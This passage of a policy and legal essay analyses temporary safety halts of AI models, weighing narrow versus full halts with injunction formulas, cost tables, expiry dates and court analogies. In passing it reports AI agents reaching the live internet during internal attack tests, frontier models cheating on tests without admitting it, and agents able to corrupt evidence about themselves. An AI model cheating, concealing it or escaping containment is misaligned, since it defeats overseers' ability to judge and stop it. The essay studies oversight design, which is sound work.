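The left side is the expected cost of wrongly refusing the injunction, and the right side is the expected cost of wrongly granting it. Suppose the small firm whose account the bank's agent is emptying has a 40 percent chance of winning. Without an injunction the firm will collapse, at a cost of €3 million, and with one the bank will lose €1 million that it can never recover. The left side is 0.4 × €3 million, or €1.2 million, and the right side is 0.6 × €1 million, or €600,000. The formula favors the injunction even though the firm will probably lose. (The Supreme Court's later test asks whether the plaintiff is likely to win, so a judge today might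 refuse.)

Posner described the formula as a summary of the usual factors, not a new legal standard. Judge Luther Swygert dissented, objecting that nobody could put numbers on P, Hp or Hd and that the majority had not tried. Lichtman (2002), in *Uncertainty and the Standard for Preliminary Relief*, argues more specifically that a court unsure who will win is usually just as unsure how large the harms are, so the rule should allow for both kinds of uncertainty. Even in Posner's own court, the formula did not displace the older test, according to Will, who wrote in *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance* that the court had soon reaffirmed the traditional standards.

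These are good reasons not to treat the result as exact, but the formula is still useful. A decision-maker who uses it has to consider both mistakes, and anyone who disagrees with the result has to say which number is wrong.

The formula needs one change for a safety halt. It counts the defendant's loss only if the plaintiff turns out to be wrong, which makes sense in a lawsuit because nobody is entitled to profit from breaking the law. But a hospital that relies on a halted model loses it whether or not the model was dangerous. The cost of a safety halt therefore counts in full, and the simpler test is whether the halt avoids more expected harm than it costs:

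p × L × r > C

Here p is the probability that the harm will happen during the period if nobody acts, L is the size of the harm, r is the share of the risk that the halt removes, and C is the total cost to the developer, its users and everyone else.

The two tests give almost the same answer when the possible harm is far larger than the cost of the halt, but they diverge as the cost approaches the harm. If a halt costs as much as the disaster it would prevent, it is justified under Posner's formula, with P as the chance of the disaster, whenever that chance is above 50 percent. It is never justified under the simpler test, because it can at best break even.

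### A two-week halt in numbers

Suppose someone discovers a jailbreak that gets a model to write code that can shut down hospital networks. An attack would do $10 billion of harm. Switching the model off for everyone for two weeks would remove all the risk and cost $420 million, or $30 million a day. Blocking only its coding work for the same two weeks would remove 80 percent of the risk and cost $42 million, or $3 million a day.

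If the chance of an attack in those two weeks is 2 percent, the expected harm is $200 million. The narrow halt avoids $160 million of this and costs $42 million, for a gain of $118 million. The full halt avoids all $200 million but costs $420 million, for a loss of $220 million.

| Chance of an attack | Gain from the narrow halt | Gain from the full halt | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −$2 million | −$370 million | No halt |
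| 2% | $118 million | −$220 million | Narrow halt |
| 10% | $758 million | $580 million | Narrow halt |
| 18.9% | $1,470 million | $1,470 million | Either |
| 30% | $2,358 million | $2,580 million | Full halt |

The full halt costs $378 million more than the narrow one and removes the remaining fifth of the risk. The extra cost is worth paying only if the chance of an attack is above about 19 percent.

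The full halt is better than doing nothing once the chance is above 4.2 percent, so an official who compares only those two options will order a full halt at 10 percent, even though the narrow halt would be $178 million better. The official has to ask what a narrower halt would achieve before ordering a wide one.

Real costs are harder to find. OpenAI says its stricter security after the Hugging Face attack brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release was some weeks late, partly because of the pause and partly because of extra safety work afterwards, so it is unclear how much of the delay the pause caused.

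Narrow halts also have drawbacks. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's classifiers to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including some that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" catches more attacks, but it also blocks more requests from ordinary programmers. After the June halt, CyberScoop expected the new classifier to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending computer systems. If defenders find fewer flaws as a result, the narrow halt may slightly increase the risk it is meant to reduce.

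Limiting access to approved customers has a different drawback, which is that it helps some businesses and not their competitors. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, accepted the need for testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

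### When the numbers are uncertain

Attackers might still find ways to get code out of the model during a narrow halt. If the narrow halt therefore removes only half the risk, the full halt becomes the better choice when the danger is more than about 7.6 percent likely, instead of 19 percent. If the danger is only 2 percent likely, the narrow halt is worth its cost as long as it removes at least 21 percent of the risk, and the full halt would lose money even if the narrow one did nothing at all. Such leaks therefore matter most when the danger is moderately likely.

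The amount of blocked behavior that gets through a narrow halt can also rise suddenly. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks that unlock one specific behavior from a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful ones. A block on code might hold against many specific jailbreaks and then fail almost completely when someone finds a universal one. An authority that relies on a narrow halt should decide in advance what discovery would make it switch off the whole model.

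The two sides may also disagree about the probability of an attack, as they did in June. Suppose officials put it at 20 percent and the developer puts it at 0.1 percent. The table shows the loss from each decision compared with the best one.

| Decision | Loss if the developer is right | Loss if the officials are right |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | $0 | $1,580 million |
| Narrow halt | $34 million | $22 million |
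| Full halt | $410 million | $0 |

Although the narrow halt is never the best choice here, it is never a bad one, so a decision-maker who can't tell who is right should usually begin with it while someone neutral tests the model. This argument depends on the narrow halt working. If it removed only a fifth of the risk and the officials were right, it would lose more than $1.2 billion compared with a full halt.

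Both sides have reasons to exaggerate, so it helps to break the disagreement into smaller questions. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attack requires, and how easily someone could discover the technique. The first two scores concern the size of the harm, and the other two concern how likely it is in the near future. Anthropic designed the scores for its own industry, but an outside laboratory could apply them, and officials could explain which score they dispute. Lutnick's June letter gave no specifics about the security concern, so Anthropic had little to respond to.

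A halt should also require some minimum probability or severity of harm. Anthropic argued in June that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. That is an exaggeration if some jailbreaks can be fixed in days, but the point is sound because every current model has jailbreaks. Finding one is little evidence of danger until someone works out what it lets people do that they couldn't do already.

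Irreversible harm justifies a halt at a lower probability. Deaths in a hospital are irreversible, for example, while a bank can refund a forged payment. If the harm were valued at $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the full halt would be better than the narrow one at any probability above 1.9 percent, so it would be the right choice at 2 percent.

People may reasonably refuse to put a price on deaths, but officials can then run the test backwards. An official who orders the full halt at a 2 percent chance, when the narrow one is available, is in effect treating the harm as worse than a loss of about $95 billion. The official can ask whether the attack in question could plausibly be that harmful.

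A halt can do irreversible harm as well. In the case behind Posner's formula, a small manufacturer of surgical staplers had cut off the distributor that accounted for 99 percent of its business. The trial judge ordered it to keep the distributor until trial, and two months later it filed for bankruptcy. Posner doubted that the injunction had caused the bankruptcy, while Swygert thought the injunction might have helped destroy the company. Cruise's driverless service never returned from a suspension that was supposed to be temporary. Even a two-week halt may put a small company out of business if it sells only the halted product, though a large developer can survive one.

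### When more time is worth having

Halting a system gives people time to learn whether it is dangerous. Economists have studied the value of this kind of delay since 1974, when *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher) considered decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Because the owner can't restore the land after building on it, waiting keeps both choices open. The OECD explains that keeping an option open has value when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more.

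Publishing a model's weights is an irreversible action of this kind. Suppose publication would gain $100 million if the model is safe and lose $300 million if it is dangerous, and the chance that it is dangerous is 20 percent. Publishing today has an expected gain of 0.8 × $100 million − 0.2 × $300 million, or $20 million. If a two-week test would reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer could wait and publish only if it is safe, for an expected gain of 0.8 × $100 million, or $80 million. Waiting is better if the delay costs less than the $60 million difference.

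Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If B₁ is the result of acting and B₀ the result of not acting, the option value is

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first part is the average result if the developer learns the truth and then chooses. The second is the best average result if the developer has to choose now. The difference is never negative, because a developer who learns something useless can make the same choice as before.

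Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. If the developer delays for two weeks without testing the model, it faces the same uncertain decision at the end and has lost two weeks.

The same reasoning applies to extending a halt. Suppose the two weeks are over in the hospital example. There are several possibilities:

- The developer has repaired the model, and tests put the chance of an attack in the next two weeks at 0.2 percent. Another two weeks of the narrow halt would avoid $16 million of expected harm at a cost of $42 million, so it should end.
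- The fault remains, and the chance is still 2 percent. The narrow halt is worth another $118 million, so it should continue.
- The fault remains, and officials want to extend a full halt. It would again lose $220 million, unless the extra time brings a repair or a discovery worth more than that, and the developer couldn't get it with the model partly running.
- Attackers are simply waiting for the model to return, and nobody is repairing it. Another two weeks would postpone the attack without preventing it, so either halt would cost money for almost nothing.

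Extending a halt is worthwhile only if the extra time reduces the risk or brings information, and that benefit outweighs the drawbacks of a longer halt. OpenAI's September pause did well on this test. According to The Tribune, agents that OpenAI set to attack its own research systems reached the live internet. Restarting without looking for these weaknesses would have left the agents' routes to the internet open.

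### Short expiry dates and reasoned renewal

An authority knows least about a danger on the day it orders a halt. Within two weeks, engineers may have found the fault, testers may have compared the model with its competitors, and customers may have discovered what they can't do without the model. Any of these findings could justify changing the halt. Posner made a similar point about injunctions. He noted that the balance of harms may change if an injunction lasts for years, and that the trial judge should remember this when asked to modify it.

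If a halt has no expiry date, someone has to ask for it to be reviewed. The authority has little reason to reopen its own decision, since officials will face more criticism for an attack after a restart than for keeping the halt in place another week. The company has good reason to ask, but it may hesitate if it needs the authority's goodwill. An expiry date makes the authority review the halt even if nobody asks, and a duty to give reasons makes it explain what it found.

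A wide halt should expire sooner than a narrow one, because each day it continues after the problem is fixed costs more. Suppose the developer repairs the model in the hospital example on day 5. A full halt that runs until day 14 then wastes $270 million over nine days, while one that expires on day 7 wastes $60 million over two. For the narrow halt, the figures are $27 million and $6 million.

The expiry date should also depend on when new information will arrive. If a laboratory needs ten days to test a repair, officials will renew a three-day order for the same reasons they issued it. After several such renewals, they may start renewing out of habit. To prevent this, they should have to state in each renewal what they have learned since the last decision, why a narrower halt would not be enough, and how the extra time will be used.

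If Lutnick's order of June 12 had expired after fourteen days, he would have had to explain what danger remained to keep Fable 5 offline after June 26. He might have had good reasons to renew the order, but Anthropic and its customers would have known those reasons and when he would next have to decide.

The main objection to expiry dates is that a dangerous system might restart by default. Officials may miss the deadline, tests may run late, or a developer could delay handing over its records until the order runs out. If the chance of an attack is 20 percent, letting the whole model back for two weeks gives up the $1,580 million that a full halt would have gained, far more than the $420 million cost of keeping a safe model off for two weeks too long.

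A narrow halt can instead replace a full one when the full one expires. If officials miss the deadline in the hospital example, the model comes back but still can't work on code. The mistake then costs $22 million instead of $1,580 million, provided the block works. The narrow halt should have its own, later expiry date, so that it doesn't become permanent through neglect. The law could also pause the countdown to expiry while a developer withholds evidence the authority has requested, and require the developer to warn the authority a few days before it restarts the model.

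These precautions are not enough where the harm is both likely and irreversible and no narrow halt would contain it. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, it would have been reckless to let the fleet fly again just because a deadline had passed. An AI model that had twice helped cause deaths on that scale should stay off until its developer shows that it is safe. The authority should still have to review the halt at fixed dates and publish its reasons, but the model should stay off even if the authority misses a date.

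## Whether the temporary and revisable character of court decisions carries over

An authority that reviews a halt at fixed dates and publishes its reasons acts much as a court does with an interim order. The resemblance matters because few of the people who stop AI systems are elected. Judges, regulators' staff and company safety teams decide what millions of people may use, and anyone who loses a service can fairly ask why those people got to decide. One answer is to copy the courts, on the argument that people can more easily accept an unelected body's decision if the body only suspends an act, hears both sides and gives reasons, and if someone else can overrule it.

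### Where the argument comes from

In *The Federalist 78*, Alexander Hamilton (1788) defended the proposed federal courts of the United States by pointing out how little they could do alone. He wrote that Congress controls the money and the president commands the force, but judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and need the executive to carry out their decisions. He concluded that liberty had nothing to fear from the courts by themselves but everything to fear if they joined with another branch. He also expected strict rules and precedents to limit judges' discretion.

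Hamilton's argument for courts does not depend on their decisions being temporary. He wanted judges to declare unconstitutional laws void, not to suspend them. He considered courts safe because they judge but leave action to others. In June the Commerce Department both judged and acted when it assessed the danger of Fable 5, wrote the restriction and threatened the penalties. An expiry date would have shortened the order without separating these roles.

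The idea that someone should be able to overrule the court comes from arrangements that Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and two parts of Australia adopted between 1982 and 2006, which Gardbaum (2013) describes in *The New Commonwealth Model of Constitutionalism*. Courts there can review laws for rights violations, but the legislature can have the final word by an ordinary majority vote. Lawyers call this weak judicial review. Under strong judicial review, as in the United States, an ordinary law cannot reverse the courts' reading of the constitution. Gardbaum argues that a judicial role in protecting rights is easier to defend when judges don't have the last word.

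Forms of weak review differ in what happens if the legislature does nothing. A Canadian court can refuse to apply a law, which then has no effect unless the legislature overrides the court. A British court can only declare a law incompatible with human rights, and the law stays in force until Parliament changes it. Most halts on AI follow the Canadian pattern. Under the British pattern, a regulator could declare a model dangerous, but the model would keep running until elected politicians intervened, which would be more democratic but of little use in an emergency.

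Canada's Supreme Court can also declare a law invalid but delay the effect to give legislators time to replace the law. An AI regulator could similarly announce that a halt will begin in thirty days unless the developer repairs the fault. Such a delay would be more suitable for a missing privacy notice than for an attack on hospitals.

According to *Weak-Form Judicial Review and American Exceptionalism* (2012), Commonwealth legislatures had rarely if ever used their power to overrule courts. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) suggests that this is because a Canadian legislature that overrides a court appears to be saying that rights don't matter, when it may only disagree with the judges about what those rights require. Similarly, an official who lifts a safety halt early appears to accept a danger, when she may only consider it smaller than others do. Published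 restart conditions make her decision easier because she can say that the developer has met them.

Waldron mainly argues against strong judicial review. He imagines a citizen who disagrees with a decision and asks about the people who made it, "Why them? Why not me?" Legislators can answer that she had an equal vote in choosing them, but the nine Supreme Court justices cannot. His argument assumes a working democracy in which most people respect rights but disagree about what they are.

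Waldron's principle does not cover courts that review officials, because almost everyone accepts that officials need legal authority for what they do. A judge could therefore have canceled Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter without violating it. Lutnick could have only partly answered the citizen's question, because an elected president chose him but Congress had not clearly given him power to halt a chatbot.

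Waldron also argues that a decision's legitimacy depends partly on whether a fairer procedure was available. This is a better reason for allowing temporary halts than the fact that they end. If an AI agent is attacking hospitals, a legislature cannot debate and vote on a halt that afternoon, but it could do so within six months. A halt by an unelected body is therefore easiest to defend at the start and becomes harder to defend as elected politicians have more time to act.

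Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replies to Waldron that courts and legislatures should both be able to veto laws that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights, even if judges are no better than legislators at defining those rights. These vetoes protect people from their government, and a government's halt on an AI system is a restriction on people. His argument therefore gives more support to letting a court block a halt than to letting each of several agencies stop a dangerous model.

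### Courts are less flexible than they look

The argument for copying courts is based on interim relief, which is temporary and revisable. Final judgments, however, are meant to end the dispute. The loser may appeal but normally cannot bring the same claim again. In *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995), the Supreme Court held that even Congress cannot make federal courts reopen their final judgments.

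Orders about future conduct are easier to revise. In 1852 the Supreme Court ordered a company to raise or remove its bridge over the Ohio River at Wheeling because it obstructed shipping. Congress then declared the bridge lawful, and in 1856 the Court accepted that its order no longer applied. Congress could undo an injunction against an AI company in the same way if the injunction rested on a statute. It could not do so if the judge relied on the Constitution, as Judge Rita Lin partly did when she stopped the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic.

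An order that a higher court can revise may still remain in force for months, because American injunctions and European Commission decisions normally continue to apply during an appeal.

An interim order can also settle a matter in practice. In April 2026 a federal court in Colorado suspended enforcement of a state law against discrimination by AI systems, which Elon Musk's company xAI was challenging. The law was due to take effect on June 30. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order came four days after xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly requested it. The court had not decided whether the law was valid. State legislators were already reconsidering the law, according to Baker McKenzie. If they replace it, a court may never need to rule on its validity.

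The suspension is temporary, but it permanently shields companies from state penalties for some violations. The state cannot penalize companies for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. If a company's biased system rejects a job applicant during that period, the state cannot penalize the company for it, even if the court later upholds the law.

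In a smaller example from trademark law, Judge Eumi Lee barred OpenAI in February 2026 from using the name "cameo" for features of its video generator, Sora, during a lawsuit over the name by the video service Cameo (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit*, 2026). Once a company has renamed a feature and users have learned the new name, the company has little reason to change back, even if it wins the lawsuit.

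Such orders can also influence companies outside the case. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024) argues that lawsuits already regulate AI by determining who can seek redress and which harms count, and that ignoring this role is a mistake.

### Which features of a court order carry over

| Feature | Does it carry over to AI? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| A named party | Only if someone knows who controls the system | The order goes to whoever can stop the system, who may not be its developer. |
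| A precise forbidden act | With changes | The order describes something engineers can detect and says which versions it covers. |
| A hearing | Yes, though often after the halt begins | People who depend on the system take part. |
| Public reasons | With changes | The authority explains the danger but keeps the method of attack confidential. |
| A deposit against a wrongful halt | Mostly not | The government pays for unjustified delay instead. |
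| An appeal | Yes, if it is quick | The court has a deadline. |
| Change when the facts change | Yes | The authority reviews the halt on a schedule, without waiting for a request. |

A judge has to address an order to someone. This is simple when a developer runs the model on its own servers, but in July Hugging Face stopped an attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. Perez notes that OpenAI identified the agents as its own four days later, so a judge on the first day would have had no company to name.

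Naming the developer may not be enough either. At a hearing in the Pentagon case, Anthropic's lawyer said the company could not turn off, change or monitor a model that the military was using, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Only the military could stop that copy. A court that ordered it to do so would face the weakness Hamilton described, because judges rely on the executive to carry out their decisions. For copies in private hands, Perez proposes an emergency power over infrastructure that would let officials go to the cloud provider instead of the developer.

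The "cameo" order was easy to write precisely, because anyone can see what OpenAI calls a feature. Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* discusses an earlier decision, from March 2025, in which Judge Lee refused music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic over training Claude on song lyrics. She found their request too broad and was not persuaded that the harm was irreparable. It is harder for an outsider to check whether a finished model contains a song than to check whether a menu contains a word.

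Models also change while a case continues, so a name is a poor way to identify what an order restricts. Lutnick's letter, as quoted in the Harvard Law Review, restricted the "Claude Fable 5 Model". If Anthropic repaired Fable 5 and kept the name, the safe version would remain restricted, while a nearly identical model with a new name might not be. An order should instead identify the dangerous ability, the versions known to have it, and a test for deciding whether a later version still has it.

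Judges can order a government agency to correct specific failures in an AI system without stopping the agency from using AI elsewhere. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a study of how courts should review government use of AI, recommends injunctions of this kind.

Hearings carry over well to AI halts, because the developer usually knows more about its model than the authority does. In an emergency, the hearing can come after the halt. But courts mainly hear the parties to a case and depend on them to disagree. In Colorado, the three parties that asked for the suspension were on the same side, so none of them opposed it on behalf of the people the law was meant to protect. A hearing about a halted model should include some of its users, such as hospitals. If the authority and the developer agree to restart the model, someone else should be assigned to test their evidence.

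Perez warns that a capable agent can corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it, a problem courts rarely face with other machines. He cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every frontier model tried to cheat and none reliably admitted it. An investigator therefore needs records from outside the agent's control and should not rely on the agent's explanation of what it did.

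Public reasons let outsiders judge whether a halt makes sense, but Waldron doubts that judges' reasons are as useful as people suppose. He argues that judges worry about their own authority, so they write mostly about legal texts and earlier cases. In *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court's 1973 abortion decision, he finds only a couple of paragraphs on the moral importance of reproductive rights in a fifty-page opinion. When the British House of Commons debated abortion in 1966, members discussed the moral and practical questions for about a hundred pages of the official record.

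AI cases also tend to depend on legal definitions. The appeal over Perplexity's shopping agent depended on who "accesses" a computer, and a ruling on Fable 5 would have depended on whether using a model is an export. A judge can answer such questions correctly without telling the public whether the system is dangerous. An authority that orders a safety halt should therefore explain not only its legal power but also what harm it expects, how likely that harm is, and why a narrower halt would not prevent it.

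Some of the evidence has to stay secret, since publishing a jailbreak would help attackers. "Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement" suggests protecting companies' trade secrets by showing the evidence confidentially to the court and, where appropriate, to the challenger's experts, which would also work here. The developer needs the details of a jailbreak anyway to repair its model.

An intelligence report is more difficult, because showing it to the developer might expose the source. A judge could read it alone, but then nobody who understands the model would be there to question it. An independent technical expert with a security clearance could do some of that questioning, but the developer still could not answer evidence it had not seen.

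Of these features, the deposit transfers least well. In a private lawsuit the claimant posts it as a bond, but the American government is exempt, and a developer that pauses its own work has nobody to compensate it. A deposit also doesn't compensate customers, who may lose more than the developer. The law could instead make the government pay for each day it keeps a model off after the developer has met the published restart condition. Officials could still act quickly at the start, because the government would pay only for unjustified delay at the end.

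An appeal helps a halted developer only if it is decided before competitors take its customers. In 2025 Judge Richard Leon refused emergency relief to Alexi, an AI company that had lost access to the legal database Fastcase. Alexi said it would lose revenue, customers and its competitive position, but Leon called the harm "primarily economic", according to LawNext's *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025). A developer that asked a judge to suspend a halt during an appeal might also be refused, even if rivals were releasing better models. Its chances might be better if the halt threatened to put it out of business.

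Revising an order when the facts change suits AI better than most subjects, because engineers can repair software in days and repeat a test as often as they like. Courts usually wait for one side to request a change, which is too slow for a model whose developer updates it every few weeks. The authority should review the order after each major update as well as on fixed dates.

### What a later decision cannot put back

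Judges often use interim orders to keep the parties' positions as they were until the case ends. Lin's order restored Anthropic's legal position but could not restore its business, since the department remained free to "look for a more permissive AI vendor", as MeriTalk quotes her. The order gave Anthropic only a fair chance of keeping a customer. A developer whose model returns after a halt is in much the same position if its customers have already rebuilt their software around a competitor's model.

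Canceling an AI system's past decisions can do new harm. "Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement" imagines a system that decides masses of claims. If a court finds the system unlawful and cancels all its decisions, people who were rightly receiving money might lose it. The court may do better to send the matter back to the agency and leave the decisions in force for the time being, unless the system consistently refused benefits to people who were entitled to them. Even if the court cancels the decisions in that case, the overdue payments will not restore a home that someone lost while waiting.

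Other harms happen before anyone can issue an order. Perez finds that existing institutions can stop systems once the harm is visible, especially if it affects much of the public. They are much weaker against small harms that need stopping before they add up, and against catastrophes that develop too quickly for a court or agency to gather evidence. Making orders easier to revise doesn't help with either problem. A developer has to guard against sudden catastrophes by limiting in advance what the system can do.

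Perez also examined what was missing in incidents where someone might have stopped a harmful system but nobody did. It was mostly legal authority in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, and mostly the technical means in cases of physical harm and AI agents. Court-like procedures could help a new authority use its power fairly in the first group, but they would achieve little in the second until engineers had built a way to stop the system.

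### Whether courts are fast enough

Wilf-Townsend argues that courts work too slowly to control AI. By one count he cites, people had filed 105 copyright lawsuits against AI companies by the spring of 2026. In the first months of that year, the court file in The New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft grew from entry 1,082 to entry 1,266, and both entries concerned disputes over evidence. Over roughly the same time, Anthropic's annualized revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion.

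Meanwhile, the investment that makes judges reluctant to rule against AI companies keeps growing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend an amount in 2026 that would rank between the economies of Sweden and Argentina. Wilf-Townsend doubts that a judge will now rule that training on freely available text is unlawful. Delay can also discourage useful AI, since a company may keep a medical system off the market because no court has settled who is liable for its mistakes.

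Judges have acted quickly in other AI cases. On March 9, Anthropic sued over the government's ban, and 17 days later Lin paused the ban until the court could decide the case (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). The Amsterdam court ruled on Grok's undressing function within three months of the function's release. Colorado's suspension took four days, but the parties had agreed on it, so it is weak evidence that judges act quickly.

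These examples limit Wilf-Townsend's argument more than they refute it. He himself counts Lin's injunction as fast relief, and adds that Anthropic would have suffered lasting damage if she had refused it and let the case continue at the usual pace. Courts can quickly order one party to stop one act, which is all a temporary halt requires, but they take years to decide whether a whole practice, such as training on copyrighted books, is lawful.

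His point about investment still matters for temporary halts. A judge who weighs the hardship on each side will see more harm in stopping a product that millions of people rely on than in stopping a new feature. A claimant who waits a year may find it harder to win a halt, even if the danger is the same. Wilf-Townsend recommends clear rules, outside auditors and faster court procedures, and he wants judges to reconsider how much more evidence is worth waiting for. An auditor's report would be particularly useful for interim relief, because the judge would have independent evidence on the first day.

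### Agencies, developers and automatic monitors

The argument for copying the courts is partly right for an agency. A short order limits the damage from a mistake, but an agency both judges and acts, so Hamilton's reason for trusting courts doesn't apply to it, and someone outside the agency has to review the evidence. Gardbaum's model offers a sensible sequence, in which legislators consider rights before they pass a law, courts review it afterwards, and legislators may then respond. For AI, the legislature would set the triggers in advance, the agency would order the halt, a court would review it, and the legislature could change the rules if it disagreed with the result.

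Voters have more influence over an agency than over a court, because elected politicians usually choose its head. That helps answer Waldron's question, but it also makes it easier for a government to use the agency against a company it dislikes. Lutnick could revise his order on Fable 5 whenever he wanted. That mainly helped his department, because no court reviewed the order and the public could not read it until Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

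A developer doesn't need a public mandate to switch off its own product, although it may owe its customers notice and a substitute. The argument about a mandate matters more when the developer wants to restart the product, because that can endanger people outside the company. They may reasonably ask why managers who profit from the model should decide. So a developer should give public reasons and allow outside review before restarting, even if it needed neither to pause.

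Governments can also get around the limits on their own power by asking a developer to pause voluntarily. Perez explains that the US government relied on voluntary agreements when it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, and that OpenAI complied under protest. Because the government issued no order, OpenAI had nothing to appeal. If the government had to make such requests in writing and publish its reasons, outsiders could at least see who had really decided.

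An automatic monitor cannot meet the conditions at all. It can cut off an agent that crosses a limit, but it gives nobody a hearing and cannot consider whether the case is an exception. It has force without judgment, the reverse of how Hamilton described the courts. Any legitimacy it has comes from the people who set the limit and from how little harm its mistakes do.

Perez's simplest example of a stop, the red button beside an escalator, works on the second basis. Anyone may press it without permission because the danger is obvious and stopping is usually safe. People can still fail to press it when they should. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, and he later died. An unnecessary stop can also injure people. Using a monitor avoids the hesitation those riders showed, but it can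 raise false alarms.

An automatic stop should therefore be narrow and brief, and a person should take over quickly. In the bank's case, a monitor could hold a single payment to an unfamiliar supplier and alert the duty officer, who would have an hour to release it or keep it on hold. The officer can call the customer, record a reason and change her mind when the supplier sends proof. If she wants to stop all the agent's payments for a week, she should need approval from someone who did not set the monitor's limit.
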